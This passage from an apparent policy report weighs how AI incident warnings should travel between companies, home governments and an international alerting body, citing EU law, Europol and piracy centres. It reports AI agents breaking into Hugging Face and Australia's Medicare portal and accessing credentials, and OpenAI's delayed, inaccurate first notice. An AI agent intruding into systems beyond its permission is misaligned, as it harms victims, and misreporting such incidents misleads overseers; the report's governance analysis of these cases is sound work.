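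Trump and Xi were due to take the idea further at the Asia-Pacific summit (APEC) in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. According to VOA, Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed the channel's thresholds or staff, or that it has begun to operate.

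The channel is good evidence that Washington will accept incident notices between governments even though it rejects a global body. Stan reports that Kratsios made this distinction after the summit, when he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But a channel between two governments helps Australia or Brazil only if one of those two governments decides to pass the warning on.

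An undated policy memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, offers a much more detailed design. The two governments would report incidents to each other within 48 hours through their existing secure points of contact. They would report any case in which an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. Each report would describe the model, the failure, its effects, whether the company had contained it and what would happen next. National AI institutes would coordinate the exchange, and an international institute might take over later.

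The memo's financial trigger is $200,000, far below the $1 billion of damage in the American state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. It would produce many reports unrelated to national security, which could help both sides practise but might also make an urgent notice easier to miss. The memo's deadline would work better if it ran from the discovery of an incident rather than from the incident itself. In the Hugging Face case, a deadline counted from the incident would have passed before OpenAI knew it had anything to tell its government.

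The memo proposes voluntary, confidential reporting without penalties, to win both governments' consent. Developers from both countries would review the reports in a joint working group. Companies might object to this, since their closest competitors would learn of their failures.

### Other proposals built on states

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) describes how a home government could process company reports. Developers, outside testers and independent researchers would send structured reports to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would sort them by severity and pass them to specialist groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or model theft and sabotage. Each group would decide in advance how to respond, for example by cutting off a network or revoking access. The proposal covers developers' internal use of models, where several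 of this year's incidents began.

Each country would have its own clearinghouse, and the clearinghouses would use a shared report format and agree to recognise each other's work. Mehta takes this structure from banking, where the Basel Committee sets international standards and national supervisors apply them. He also says the American part of the plan has a serious gap, because neither of the federal offices he suggests, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the AI centre CAISI at NIST, has a mandate to make companies report AI incidents.

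In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose jurisdictional certification, in which an international organisation would certify countries whose rules and enforcement met international standards, while national regulators dealt with the companies. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries the specialised chips that AI needs. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note that Trager and colleagues suggest regulating models trained with more than 10^24 operations, one hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws.

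Trager and colleagues were designing safety standards, but states could also make the prompt forwarding of warnings a condition of certification. A government that suppressed a report would then put its country's exports at risk, a penalty that the nuclear convention doesn't have. But the certifying organisation would have to find out about the suppressed report, probably from a victim or a whistleblower. Other states would also have to be willing to cut off trade in AI with the United States or China, which could cost them more than it cost the offender.

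OpenAI also wants legal authority to stay with states. Its policy paper of 21 September 2026, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, calls for international technical standards that include common protocols for reporting incidents. The United States would lead the effort, working through CAISI with AI safety institutes in other countries. National governments would decide whether and how to put the standards into law, and the standards would not amount to licensing or compulsory approval of models before release, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). An OpenAI official told Curi that the standards should cover incidents both in tests before deployment and in the real world. The Hugging Face attack came out of a test, and OpenAI believes such protocols would have helped, as Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um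 padrão global* (2026) reports.

Two days later, Sam Altman again told the Security Council that each government would decide how to bring the standards into its law. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) notes in *AI事故誰通報？* that his speech set no reporting deadline. OpenAI's position supports only part of the case for reporting through home governments. It leaves governments the power to make reporting compulsory, but a government could use that power to require companies to report directly to an international body. The secure channels Altman asked for would also not be limited to governments.

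### Which state is home for a cloud provider?

All of these proposals assume that a company has one home government. A cloud provider may have its headquarters in the United States, sign its European contracts through an Irish subsidiary and keep the machines involved in a Singapore data centre that a local company owns. All three governments could claim the report. Each could also assume that another had sent the warning, and the provider could choose the one least likely to ask questions. Developers divide their duties similarly. OpenAI makes an Irish company responsible for complying with EU rules and an American one responsible for California's, according to BlockPort's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

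A main-establishment rule can determine which government a company reports to, and the EU already applies one to cloud providers. Under its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, a provider answers to the member state where it mainly makes its decisions about managing cybersecurity risks. If it makes those decisions outside the EU, or the location is unclear, the state where it carries out its cybersecurity operations is responsible. If that is unclear too, responsibility goes to the state where the provider has its largest workforce in the EU. A provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in a member state where it offers services. Providers must send the authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. If the incident concerns other member states, those authorities must inform those states and the EU's cybersecurity agency without undue delay.

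NIS2 shows that legislators can define a cloud provider's home state precisely enough for its lawyers to identify the right office before an emergency. Home-state routing also needs a duty to forward warnings, which NIS2 includes. But this duty rests on common EU legislation, and a member state that ignores it can be taken to the EU's Court of Justice. A worldwide rule assigning each company to the state of its main establishment would have no such legal support unless states agreed a treaty.

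A worldwide rule would also concentrate power. The three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are all headquartered in the United States, so the US government would decide what other countries learned from them. Until October, it was blocking American companies from giving even Britain early access to their models. The rule would leave out the host state too, even though its officials can reach the machines. States could require the provider to send the host state a copy of each report, but the provider would then be notifying two authorities at once, as EU law already requires of manufacturers when attackers exploit flaws in their products.

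## The case for notifying both at once

Under parallel notification, officials in the home state can start work on an incident immediately, but they can't keep it secret from other countries. A home government has to know about an emergency before it can seize logs or shut down an agent, but it doesn't have to be the only one that knows. The FBI could have removed the back doors from American Exchange servers just as well if an international office had received a warning about them the same morning.

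The home government does lose control over the timing and wording of the first warning abroad. If it wanted to assure a rival power that a runaway agent wasn't a deliberate attack, it would have to do so within minutes or hours.

### Three versions of parallel notification

In the simplest version, the company fills in one form, and a shared system delivers it to the home government and the alerting body simultaneously, with the same text, reference number and time stamp. If the company had to write two forms, an engineer in the middle of an emergency may forget the second, or the company could give each recipient a different account. The drawback is that mistakes also reach both recipients. If a developer blames the wrong customer or pastes in a working exploit, home officials have no chance to correct the report before the alerting body reads it.

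A government that won't accept notifying both at once might accept a short head start. The company would report to its home government first, and the alerting body would get the report if the government hadn't forwarded it by a fixed deadline. Officials would have time to check the facts, remove secrets and call the affected states themselves. Only forwarding the report should cancel the deadline, because otherwise an official could block the report by replying that the matter is under review. If the company had to send the report at the deadline, the government could use the waiting period to talk the company out of it. A system that already holds the report and releases it automatically would make that harder.

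Security researchers have used similar deadlines for years. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, reports each one to the software's maker. If the maker hasn't fixed the flaw, the team normally publishes the details after 90 days, or after seven days if attackers are already using it. The maker can ask for a short extension but can't cancel the deadline. This is only a partial precedent, because software makers have much less power over Project Zero than a government has over a company on its territory.

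A sealed notice gives the home government more control. The company sends officials a readable report and deposits an encrypted copy with the alerting body, which can see that the copy exists and when it arrived. The body may open the copy only under an agreed condition, for example if the government misses its deadline or another state reports damage that fits. Several independent institutions could each hold part of the key, so the body couldn't open the copy early. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic (2012) examined such arrangements in *Information Escrows*. In one example, a third party holds a harassment complaint until somebody else complains about the same person.

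A sealed notice warns nobody until it is opened. If it opens only when another state reports matching damage, the warning comes too late for the first victim, and a theft of model weights could stay secret indefinitely if nobody uses them. The notice is mainly useful as evidence, because its time stamp shows when the company knew. It would therefore work better as an attachment than as the whole report. The company could send both recipients a short, open notice on how to recognise and block the agent, and seal the details that an attacker could reuse.

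### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU already has a version of simultaneous notice in its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security rules for hardware and software products. The act's reporting route could be copied for runaway AI agents, though the act isn't aimed at them. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security, according to *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA runs the platform that carries the reports.

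Suppose a company with its main European office in the Netherlands learns at noon on Monday that criminals are breaking into its routers through an unknown flaw. Under Article 14 of the act, it has until noon on Tuesday to send an early warning that lists the member states where it knows the routers are on sale. It submits the warning once, through the platform's Dutch entry point. The warning goes to the Dutch national response team, a group of cyber incident specialists designated by the government. According to the European Commission, ENISA receives it at the same time unless exceptional circumstances apply.

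By noon on Thursday, 72 hours after the discovery, the company must describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack, what it has done about them and what users can do. It must also say how sensitive it considers the information. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notice. Reporting does not in itself increase the company's liability.

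The European Union's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2024) then requires the Dutch team to pass the notice without delay to the response teams of the other countries where the company has said the routers are available. In the AI case, the Dutch team corresponds to the home government, ENISA to the alerting body and the other teams to the affected states. One difference is that the Dutch team, rather than ENISA, distributes the warning.

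The Dutch team may also delay sending the notice to the other teams in exceptional circumstances, particularly if the manufacturer asks. It must have justified cybersecurity grounds, for instance that researchers and the manufacturer are still coordinating the disclosure of a flaw. It may wait only as long as strictly necessary, and it must immediately tell ENISA why it is waiting and when it expects to release the notice. In April 2026, the European Union (2026) published a regulation with more detailed conditions. For example, if the platform itself can no longer keep notices confidential, a team may wait until ENISA has confirmed that the problem is fixed.

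A further exception restricts what ENISA sees. It applies if the manufacturer indicates one of the following:

- attackers have exploited the flaw only in the country of the team that received the notice, as far as anyone knows
- sharing the details would be contrary to that country's essential interests
- sharing them would itself create an imminent high cybersecurity risk.

ENISA then learns only that the manufacturer has filed a notice and cited security grounds, which product the notice concerns, and the general nature of the attack. If this outline suggests a systemic risk to the EU's market, ENISA must recommend that the national team release the full notice, but it can't order the release.

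Through the act, 27 governments agreed on a parallel route for one class of urgent report, but it is too early to tell how well the route works, including whether companies use it promptly. On 29 June 2026, less than three months before the duty began, the platform wasn't yet live, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026). As of early December, there are no public figures on how many reports manufacturers have sent or how often national teams have delayed them. The act's fines, which can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, don't apply until December 2027.

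### The dispute over a single EU entry point

Two years after agreeing to this platform, EU governments rejected a central entry point for a much wider range of reports. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, to let organisations report cybersecurity and data incidents under several laws through one entry point run by ENISA. The Council's position of 21 October 2026 would replace this with national entry points.

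The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), a note of 1 June to the member states' ambassadors, reports that several delegations opposed an EU entry point. They argued that it would complicate reporting and responding to incidents, and that it might endanger information security and national security. The Council's negotiators therefore proposed national entry points that could exchange information, which might make cross-border notices easier in future. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that more than a dozen states supported this compromise, including Germany, France and Spain.

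Italy, France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Sweden had set out their objections in more detail in an informal paper, which Agenda Digitale's *Cyber, Europa divisa* describes. They wrote that every member state already had a working system for incident reports, so an EU layer could leave companies with more reporting channels. They added that most organisations required to report hardly operate across borders, and they feared that a central store of weaknesses in all 27 countries' public and private systems would become a target.

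The technology was a smaller obstacle. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), slides on a February workshop with over 150 participants from the member states, concludes that an EU entry point could accommodate different national requirements. The software industry group BSA warned that a national approach would do little to ease the burden on companies that operate across borders. CENTR, an association of national internet domain registries, disagreed, arguing that even an international company typically reports to only one member state because of establishment rules like the one in NIS2.

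Some of these objections don't apply to AI emergencies. Most of the reports in the EU dispute would concern incidents that stay within one country, whereas an AI alerting body would deal only with incidents that threaten other countries. It would also receive reports from a few dozen developers and cloud providers rather than from every hospital and water company in Europe. But the worries about a central target and national security apply at least as strongly to AI. EU governments share a court, a parliament and a cybersecurity agency, yet most of them didn't want an EU agency to receive these reports first. Governments that share none of these institutions would be harder to persuade.

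National entry points are compatible with parallel notification, though. Manufacturers already report through a national entry point under the Cyber Resilience Act, and a recital to the act anticipates that states might combine it with the one for other incidents (European Union, 2024). A working paper circulated in the Council of the EU proposed that ENISA's website should only explain when, where and how to report, and that member states should remain the "sole and direct recipient". The Council could have kept national entry points and still required each of them to send ENISA an automatic copy. The disagreement about AI is likely to be similar. A government may not mind which website a company uses, but it will care whether a copy goes abroad before its officials have read the report.

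The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, and only then can it negotiate with the Council of the EU. The title of the Council's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), doesn't list the Cyber Resilience Act among the laws to be amended, so the platform for manufacturers should remain in place whatever the two institutions agree.

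### Why Europol began to take data directly from companies

In policing, the EU moved in the opposite direction. Its police agency, Europol, helps national forces investigate cross-border crimes, and each member state has a national unit that handles contact with the agency. Under the 2016 Europol Regulation, the agency generally had to obtain personal data held by companies through one of these units or through authorities in certain countries outside the EU. If a company sent such data directly to Europol, the agency could use it only to identify which unit or authority should have it. Europol then had to forward the data and delete its own copy, unless the recipient sent it back within four months.

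This worked badly for crimes that touched many countries. A web-hosting company might find a server full of passwords stolen from people in fifteen countries without knowing who stole them or which police force to call. In its 2020 proposal to change the rules, the European Commission argued that companies had no central contact for such data. National authorities also couldn't analyse it effectively, because each saw only the part that concerned its own country and some data couldn't be tied to any country at first. An AI developer that had to warn twenty states would face much the same problem.

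Since Regulation 2022/991 took effect in June 2022, companies have been able to send personal data directly to Europol. The agency can analyse the data to identify all the national units concerned, and it must immediately forward the data and any relevant results to them. Europol can't force a company to hand over missing data, but it can tell the company what it needs or ask a member state to obtain it under national law. Europol must delete the data within four months of its last transfer unless a national unit or other authority concerned resubmits it.

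EU member states accepted a direct route from companies to Europol once their own offices couldn't see the whole of a cross-border crime. They kept the powers of compulsion for themselves, which probably made the change easier to accept. But Europol collects evidence for investigations that may last months, while an AI alerting body would have to warn people within hours. The reform also doesn't guarantee that a company's home government learns anything. Europol must forward the data to the EU countries that a crime concerns, but an American company's government may not receive it. Europol's current route is therefore closer to direct reporting than to parallel notification, which would automatically send the home government a copy.

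### Leaks and contradictory instructions

Sending a report to a second recipient creates another place from which it could be stolen or carelessly leaked. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) calls the register of unfixed flaws created by the EU's reporting duty an "extraordinary target" in the wrong hands. An alerting body's archive may also be worth stealing, because it could contain methods for escaping from an AI developer's controls.

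Sending less information is the best protection against leaks. An affected state rarely needs the agent's full log or a working copy of the exploit, so the company can give these only to its home government, or seal them. This would reduce the damage from a leak but not the chance of one, and for some incidents it wouldn't be enough. If a customer has used a model to design a pathogen, even a short description may help someone else, so the company could report only that there is a serious biological risk and whom to call. A home government that does its job will forward the warning to many other states anyway, so the extra danger from also notifying the alerting body is limited to one more archive and earlier distribution.

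Contradictory instructions are another danger. Investigators in the home state might want the developer to let an agent run for another six hours so that they can trace who is controlling it. If the alerting body tells thirty countries to block the agent during that time, the investigators may no longer be able to trace the controller. A developer that received opposite orders from the two could lose time working out which to obey.

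The simplest safeguard is to let only governments give companies orders, while the alerting body passes on facts and suggests protective measures. The common reference number would show both recipients that they were dealing with the same incident, and the home government could ask the body to hold a particular detail for a few hours. The conflict over the trace would remain, but it would also exist if companies reported only to the home government. Officials there would then settle it alone, and the hospitals at risk during those six hours would have no say in the decision.

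### Does a power to delay restore the veto?

A home government that can ask for a delay may ask for one every time. Article 16 of the Cyber Resilience Act gives some reason for concern, because it sets no maximum number of days and a nervous official could interpret "strictly necessary" broadly. When the manufacturer has invoked the essential interests of a member state, ENISA gets only an outline and can't force the national team to release the rest. A company and its government may both want to hide the same incident, and then neither has a reason to challenge the other's claim that secrecy is necessary.

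Even so, this power is weaker than a veto. Under home-state routing, officials can suppress a report without anyone abroad knowing that it exists. Under the act, ENISA at least knows that a notice exists and which product it concerns, so the national team cannot hide a delay from it. In an ordinary delay, ENISA also has the full text, the team's reasons and the expected release date. It may also pass information to a network of national cyber-crisis authorities if that information is relevant to managing a large-scale incident.

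For AI, the alerting body would need to be more than a witness, because it could not rely on an EU court and an agent can do a great deal of damage during an open-ended review. A rule for AI incidents could borrow the act's ordinary delay but omit the exception that reduces the central agency's copy to an outline. The alerting body would always receive the open notice at once, and a home government could delay only its onward distribution. The government would have to name the detail it wanted to protect and explain the danger. The delay would expire automatically after a fixed time, and renewing it should require the consent of someone outside that government, such as a panel of technical experts from several states. If lives were in immediate danger, the body could release the protective advice without waiting.

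## How much time a home government adds

An automatic limit on a government's power to delay a warning is worth having only if governments would otherwise hold warnings back for long. The AI incidents of 2026 provide little evidence on whether they would, because no public record shows a company waiting for its home government's approval to send a warning. The incidents provide much better evidence of delay inside companies. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, about 94 percent of the time between the break-in and the portal's shutdown passed before OpenAI sent its warning.

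### Where the time goes

A warning can pass through five stages:

- Detection lasts from the incident until somebody notices it.
- The company's decision lasts from then until it sends a notice. Engineers check the facts, lawyers work out whom the company must tell, and managers approve the text.
- The home government's review lasts until officials release the notice.
- The alerting body's assessment lasts until its staff decide whom to warn.
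- Onward notice lasts until somebody in the affected state who can act has read the warning.

The choice of route mainly affects how much the government's review delays the warning. Direct reporting removes the review, and parallel notification lets the government conduct it without holding up the warning. No route speeds up detection. The route could change how long the company takes to decide, but it is hard to predict whether that time would grow or shrink. Lawyers might hesitate longer over notifying a foreign organisation than a familiar regulator, but they might also fear the regulator more because it can fine the company.

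### The Medicare portal

The Australian government has released unusually detailed records of this case. A minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in Parliament on 23 November 2026, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them into a timeline. The agent got into the portal between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 am on 10 September.

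| Stage | Dates (Australian eastern time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI's decision to notify | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Home government's review | None on record | – |
| Alerting body's assessment | No such body exists | – |
| Receipt and action in Australia | 10 to 15 September | 5 days and 15 hours |

Published accounts differ slightly on the dates. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) puts the break-in on 18 June, which was still the date in California. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from that date to the Australian date of the email, but the gap was 83 days in a single time zone. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that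 OpenAI dates its discovery to mid-August, which roughly fits the internal record of 12 August. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* gives both mid-August and July, but the other accounts all point to August.

OpenAI said it spent the 29 days between its internal record and the email "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in person on 1 September, and the breach didn't come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays Guardian Australia. Altman may not have known about it, in which case the security team had gone almost three weeks without telling him that the company had broken into a foreign government's system.

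The extra time didn't make the notice fully reliable. In the email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. In its public apology on 29 September, it said that the agent had accessed some. Defenders need to know this so that they can replace exposed credentials before somebody uses them. A short notice in August that described the intrusion and said OpenAI didn't yet know whether credentials had been accessed would have been more useful than the email a month later. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted this at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, where he said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". He added that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately.

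The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia's staff found the email at 2.12 pm on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. The agency checked that inbox once a day and often received hoaxes there, according to Tom's Hardware. After the weekend, its cybersecurity team began testing whether the flaw was real, and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. The team told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber-defence agency, at 5.26 pm that day and took the portal offline at 6 pm. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until 19 September, nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing in that email, but the ASD's call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco was set for 22 September.

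### What another route would have saved

An alerting body with staff on duty could have sent OpenAI's notice to the ASD on 10 September, avoiding the wait in the inbox and perhaps the weekend delay. But Services Australia would still have had to confirm the flaw with its own testers, so this could have saved at most five and a half of the 88 days between the break-in and the shutdown. OpenAI would have saved 29 days by writing to the same neglected inbox on 12 August. It could have saved up to 54 by monitoring its own agents better.

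OpenAI's activity also involved other agencies. In its apology, the company named four Australian organisations, two of which belong to state governments, and it later added a fifth, according to TechRadar. A national focal point could have received one notice and worked out which of them to call first.

Reporting through the US government might have been faster than what OpenAI did. American and Australian intelligence agencies work together every day, so a call from the US National Security Agency to the ASD would not have looked like a hoax. If the American review had taken six hours, the warning could have reached Australia's cyber-defence agency on the day OpenAI sent it instead of five days later. Many affected states have no such relationship with the US and couldn't count on this advantage.

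The Australian response also gives a rough idea of how long a government may take to deal with a report it considers minor. Services Australia rated the incident's impact as "low" and took five days to confirm it. If an American office took that long to check each report before forwarding it, reporting through the home government would add five days. A specialised office should be quicker, since its staff would expect such reports and know whom to ask. But an office in Washington couldn't test a foreign government's portal, so if it required confirmation first, it would have to ask the foreign government, which it wouldn't yet have warned.

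The tabled messages also include a small example of a government trying to control when bad news came out. On 18 September, the security chief of Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. He had a reasonable motive, since his team was still checking the logs. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, two weeks after the earlier email.

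Longer delays are common when an agency has to report its own failures. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites a federal audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator between the financial years 2018–19 and 2024–25. In 117 of them, or 71 percent, the agency took at least 50 days to report the breach after learning of it. Services Australia was in the company's position here, so the audit isn't evidence about how governments treat reports from companies. It does suggest that public and private organisations are slow to report their own failures, and that a home government with a stake in an incident could be slow as well.

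### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the probable attackers on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

The next stages are much harder to date. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but neither Fischer and Presta nor GovAI says when. GovAI mentions the notice in a brief of 18 September, so OpenAI sent it within 60 days of identifying its agents, and possibly within hours. No date is available for any notice to the US federal government, so we can't tell from this case how long an American review takes.

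Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, but nothing in the tabled documents suggests that Services Australia had noticed anything before OpenAI's email arrived, 83 days after the agency was breached. A developer's report would therefore help an alerting body most when the victim is a poorly defended agency or hospital. Hugging Face is also an American company, so a review in Washington would have delayed the warning to its users abroad but not to the United States.

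OpenAI discovered its agent's June breach of Medicare only after the Hugging Face attack led it to search old training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. The search took at most 23 days to find the breach. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so it may still find break-ins that are nearly a year old. A rule that requires companies to report within 24 hours of discovery would not shorten the delay before discovery.

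Other developers have had similar delays. Anthropic missed a false police tip for 72 days. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini's three break-ins, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Google may have warned the victims sooner.

### What Australia's review recommended

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of the Medicare incident. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, called for recommendations on when AI companies should have to report, what should trigger a report, and which channels they should use. The terms also covered how agencies share warnings within government. The review was meant to inform Australia's work on common international standards for reporting AI safety incidents, but the terms didn't mention an international recipient for reports.

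On 10 November, the government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but kept the findings and the full report secret. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Outsiders therefore can't check how the reviewers divided the blame between OpenAI and the Australian agencies for the delay.

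Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that two of the recommendations deal with notification. Under the third, the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that covers misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, among other things. The fourth concerns ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting developers who disclose them, and is modelled on Australia's "Limited Use" rules. Those rules let the Australian Signals Directorate and the national cyber coordinator use what a company tells them about a cyber incident to help it respond, but regulators generally can't use that information to penalise the company.

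Albanese went further than the wording of the third recommendation. He told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting and that a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce a bill in Parliament in 2027. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that national AI standards due by the end of 2026 would set out how companies must notify the government, but that nobody has said how much time companies will have.

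These measures could shorten the 29 days that OpenAI spent deciding. Until they take effect, companies can choose whether to notify Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to the Australian Parliament in October, and both said they would welcome a legal duty. The reviewers also recommended that officials consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. This could lead companies to monitor their agents more closely and detect problems sooner. It could also make their lawyers more reluctant to send an early notice, so the proposed protection for prompt reports would matter more.

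Australia is asking companies to report to it directly as an affected state, without going through the US government or an alerting body. This is the fastest arrangement for Australia, provided its government replaces the public inbox with an office that is always staffed. It suits a country whose market companies don't want to lose, but works less well for a small state that companies could ignore, or in an emergency where a developer would have to comply with twenty such laws at once.

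### A worked example of government delay

No public record shows how long a home government would hold AI incident reports, but an invented example shows how occasional long holds could raise the average delay. If a government reviews 90 percent of reports in 6 hours but holds the other 10 percent for 30 days (720 hours), the mean delay is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 720 = 77.4 hours, or more than three days.

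The median delay is still only 6 hours. A government could therefore truthfully say that it forwards a typical report the same day, even though it takes a month to forward one report in ten. Anyone judging whether companies should report through home governments would need to see the longest delays as well as the median.

Suppose a backstop releases every report to the alerting body after 24 hours. The mean delay falls to 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 24 = 7.8 hours, a reduction of about 90 percent, although the government still reviews every report and most reviews take as long as before. The size of the reduction depends on how often the government would otherwise hold reports.

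| Share of reports held for 30 days | Mean delay without a backstop | Mean delay with a 24-hour backstop |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| 1% | 13.1 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 5% | 41.7 hours | 6.9 hours |
| 10% | 77.4 hours | 7.8 hours |
| 25% | 184.5 hours | 10.5 hours |

If the government never holds a report, the backstop achieves nothing. But if it holds just one report in 100, the mean delay without a backstop more than doubles. The argument for a backstop therefore holds even if governments only occasionally withhold a report for a long time.

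Officials might also take all the time a deadline allows. If they held every report for the full 24 hours, the mean delay would be 24 hours, compared with 7.8 in the original example. The backstop would then reduce the mean only if the government would otherwise have held more than about 2.5 percent of reports for a month. Requiring officials to release each report as soon as they finished reviewing it, and within 24 hours at most, might prevent some of this delay.

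The example treats all incidents as equally serious, which probably favours home-state routing, because governments have more reason to hide a disaster than a minor intrusion. If the reports held for 30 days concern incidents ten times as harmful as the rest, weighting each report by harm raises the mean delay from 77 hours to about 382, or 16 days. With the backstop, the weighted mean is 15.5 hours.

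A mean also doesn't show whether warnings arrive in time to be useful. The backstop raises the share of reports that arrive in time from 90 to 100 percent if affected states need a warning within 48 hours, but the share stays at 90 percent if they need it within 10 hours. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said in November that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics. The account gives no source for his figures, and many flaws surely take longer. But if an attack did come within 10 hours, even the normal six-hour review would use up more than half of that time, and only direct reporting or parallel notification would avoid that delay.

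These delays are small compared with OpenAI's 83 days in the Medicare case. Adding the example's mean government delay of 77 hours would have lengthened the time until Australia received the notice by only about 4 percent. But if a company reported an incident within a day of finding it, the same government delay would more than quadruple the time between discovery and warning. The choice of route will therefore matter more as companies report faster, which the new laws are meant to achieve.

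### Two piracy reporting centres in Asia

Shipping has both a direct channel and a government channel for urgent reports. The International Maritime Bureau (IMB), a branch of the International Chamber of Commerce, has run a piracy reporting centre in Kuala Lumpur since 1992. The master of a ship under attack can call it at any hour from anywhere. Its staff pass the report to the nearest coastal authority and broadcast a warning to other ships. The IMB is a private organisation with no patrol boats, so it depends on governments to send help.

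ReCAAP, an agreement among governments to combat piracy and armed robbery against ships in Asia, has run an information centre in Singapore since 2006. A ship's master reports to the coastal state, usually to its coast guard or port authority. That government's focal point passes the report to the Singapore centre, which alerts the focal points of other member states. Officials can check a report and send a patrol boat before other member states receive the alert.

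For 2023, the government network, ReCAAP, counted 63 incidents in the Straits of Malacca and Singapore, while the IMB counted 37 in the Singapore Strait, where most of the attacks in that area take place. Coast guards may hear of petty thefts that masters don't report to Kuala Lumpur, and the two centres classify incidents differently. The difference doesn't show that governments report more honestly, but it is evidence against the assumption that a network of focal points must miss incidents that a private hotline records.

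However, Indonesia and Malaysia, which border these straits, have never joined ReCAAP, although both cooperate with its centre. A ship's master can call the IMB from their waters whether or not either government is a member. An AI network built on focal points would have a similar but more serious gap if the United States or China stayed out.

Comparing the two centres doesn't show how much time a government focal point adds, because there appear to be no public figures on how long each centre takes to receive a report after an attack or to warn other ships. An AI alerting body could avoid this problem by recording when the company discovered an incident, when each office received and released the notice, and when the affected state read it.

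## What governments object to and how they can block a report

Observers usually attribute Indonesia's and Malaysia's absence from ReCAAP to worries about sovereignty. A government that wanted to stop its AI companies from warning an international alerting body would probably give the same reason. But sovereignty covers at least four separate objections, most of which would still allow some kind of direct notice. A government can also stop a report without winning this argument. In September 2026, without citing any law, the White House asked two American developers to keep new models from a British agency until US officials had reviewed them.

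### Authority over companies at home

States make the rules for companies on their territory, and many governments don't want an international body to share that job. At the India AI Impact Summit, Michael Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people and "so it must be local".

This is a good objection to a body that issues orders or fines, but a weak one to a warning. A developer that sends a notice abroad is still subject to all of its home state's laws, and officials can search its offices the same day. Officials can fairly ask to be told about the notice, because they can't supervise a company properly if they learn about its emergencies from foreigners. The objection therefore applies to notices sent without the home government's knowledge, and notifying the government and the international body in parallel answers it.

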